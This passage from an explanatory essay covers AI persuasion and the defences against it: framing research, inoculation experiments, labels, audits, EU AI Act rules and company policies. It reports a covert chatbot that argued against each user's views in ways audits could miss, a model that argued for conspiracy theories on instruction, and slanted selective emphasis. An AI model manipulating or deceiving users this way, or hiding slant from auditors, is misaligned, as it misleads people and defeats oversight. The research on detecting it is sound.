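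This worry is speculative. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries despite hearing one another's best arguments, and most of the effect of an AI conversation on political opinions disappeared within a year. But Stafford's reassurance is weakest here, because it depends on the facts eventually correcting people. People in the conspiracy experiments also often failed to sense that a persuasive argument was wrong, even on questions with known answers, so it is hard to assume that people will notice.

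### Competing arguments

In politics, people usually hear from more than one side. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how this affects framing, which means emphasising one aspect of an issue, such as free speech or public safety in a debate about an extremist group's rally. In their 2007 experiments, strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other when people received them together. The strength of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, so competition limited the effect of framing but didn't eliminate it.

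Timing can upset this balance. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A campaign whose message came last would then have an advantage even if its arguments were no better.

In those experiments, the researchers chose which messages people saw. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) instead let participants choose what to read about health care policy over a period of time. With that choice, the first frame participants saw had a lasting effect, and they resisted later ones. Druckman and colleagues attribute this to people searching for information that fits what they already think.

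For opposing arguments to cancel out, people therefore have to hear both sides, preferably before they have made up their minds. If the woman first learns about means-tested fees from a slanted chatbot, she may use its framing to decide what to read next. An equally skilled chatbot on the other side would not help unless she consulted it.

### Preparing people in advance

Another defence is to answer an argument before people meet it. McGuire compared this to vaccination in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961). He thought people are overconfident about beliefs they have never had to defend, and that a weak attack prompts them to build defences. He tested the idea on 168 students, using beliefs nearly all of them accepted, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal.

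Some students read arguments supporting a belief, some read two objections with detailed answers, and some read both. They then read a strong attack on the belief, using either the objections they had already seen or new ones. Without an attack, average agreement was 12.44 on a 15-point scale. The table shows agreement after the attack.

| What students read before the attack | Attack with the same objections | Attack with new objections |
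|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments | Not applicable | 10.54 |
| Objections and answers | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Students who read only the attack averaged 9.94. Answering objections in advance therefore protected students almost completely against those objections. It protected them against new objections only if they had also read reasons for the belief. McGuire mentions other studies in which answering some objections gave a little protection against other objections. In his own experiment, answers worked about as well after the attack as before it, which fits the effect of corrections on belief in conspiracy theories.

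A language model can produce new objections faster than anyone can answer them, so this kind of preparation may be least useful against AI. Researchers have recently tried teaching people to recognise techniques instead of particular arguments. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues found that short videos about methods such as scapegoating, false dilemmas and emotionally charged language made people better at spotting those methods. But a calm, accurate and one-sided essay on tuition uses none of them. Training can also make people too suspicious. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games meant to help people recognise fake news, and found that players had mostly become more sceptical of true and false news alike.

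### Labels and audits

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does not seem to make it much less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested this in 2025 with about 1,600 Americans, who read AI-written arguments about public policies. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how much the argument shifted their views. In Tomaino's studies, people who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more.

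Disclosing an intention to persuade is more promising, since it reduced a chatbot's effect on opinions about British policies. This makes sense if the main danger is the selective use of facts. The woman can't tell how the machine chose the five facts just from knowing that it wrote the essay, but she has a reason to ask what it left out if she knows it was meant to change her mind.

Researchers can look for slant directly by auditing a chatbot's answers. They can give it paired requests, such as one for an essay in favour of free tuition and one for an essay against it, and check whether it puts equal effort into both. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests and an AI model as the judge. Researchers can also ask the public to judge the answers. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models'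 answers to political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, thought that nearly all the models leaned left.

Neither method fully measures what an auditor wants to know. An accurate answer may seem slanted to someone who dislikes it, and two essays can show equal effort while sharing a mistaken premise. Audits can also miss slant that depends on the user. Kalla's covert chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its answers could have looked balanced on average. To detect this, auditors would have to pose as users with different opinions and hold long conversations about unrelated topics.

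### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation, and companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain that a practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions:

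- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that covertly slanted its answers about tuition might meet the condition about techniques. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts misleading information as deceptive, and cites a consumer-law ruling that even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions. The chatbot would probably not meet the condition about harm. The Commission mainly discusses physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and one person's change of mind about university funding doesn't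 fit easily under any of these. It also recommends reading the ban narrowly.

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the guidelines describe as transparent about the system's objectives, accurate, and supportive of people's ability to judge for themselves. The slanted chatbot would not fit that description, but it would not necessarily break the law. The same is probably true of much plausible slanted content.

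The Act also requires disclosure. According to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. People must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI. Publishers must label certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains that systems already on the market get more time to add markings to the content they generate. These duties concern who or what produced a text, but the experiments suggest that readers would benefit more from knowing its purpose.

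### What AI companies' own rules cover

El-Sayed and colleagues observed in 2024 that technology companies had mostly tried to prevent harmful outcomes, such as self-harm, and had paid less attention to the process of persuasion. Later company documents address that process. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, said that models should not steer users towards an agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. They allowed models to write persuasive political content for a general audience, but not content that exploits the characteristics of particular people or groups. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise tells the model not to create false impressions with technically true statements or selective emphasis, but it does not count a persuasive essay requested by a user as a lie.

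AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The new category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings.

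Written rules do not guarantee the behaviour they describe. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations when Costello and colleagues told it to, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused. But the researchers were testing whether a model would deceive people on instruction, so their results do not show how often an uninstructed model gives a user the five facts on one side of a question and leaves out the five on the other.
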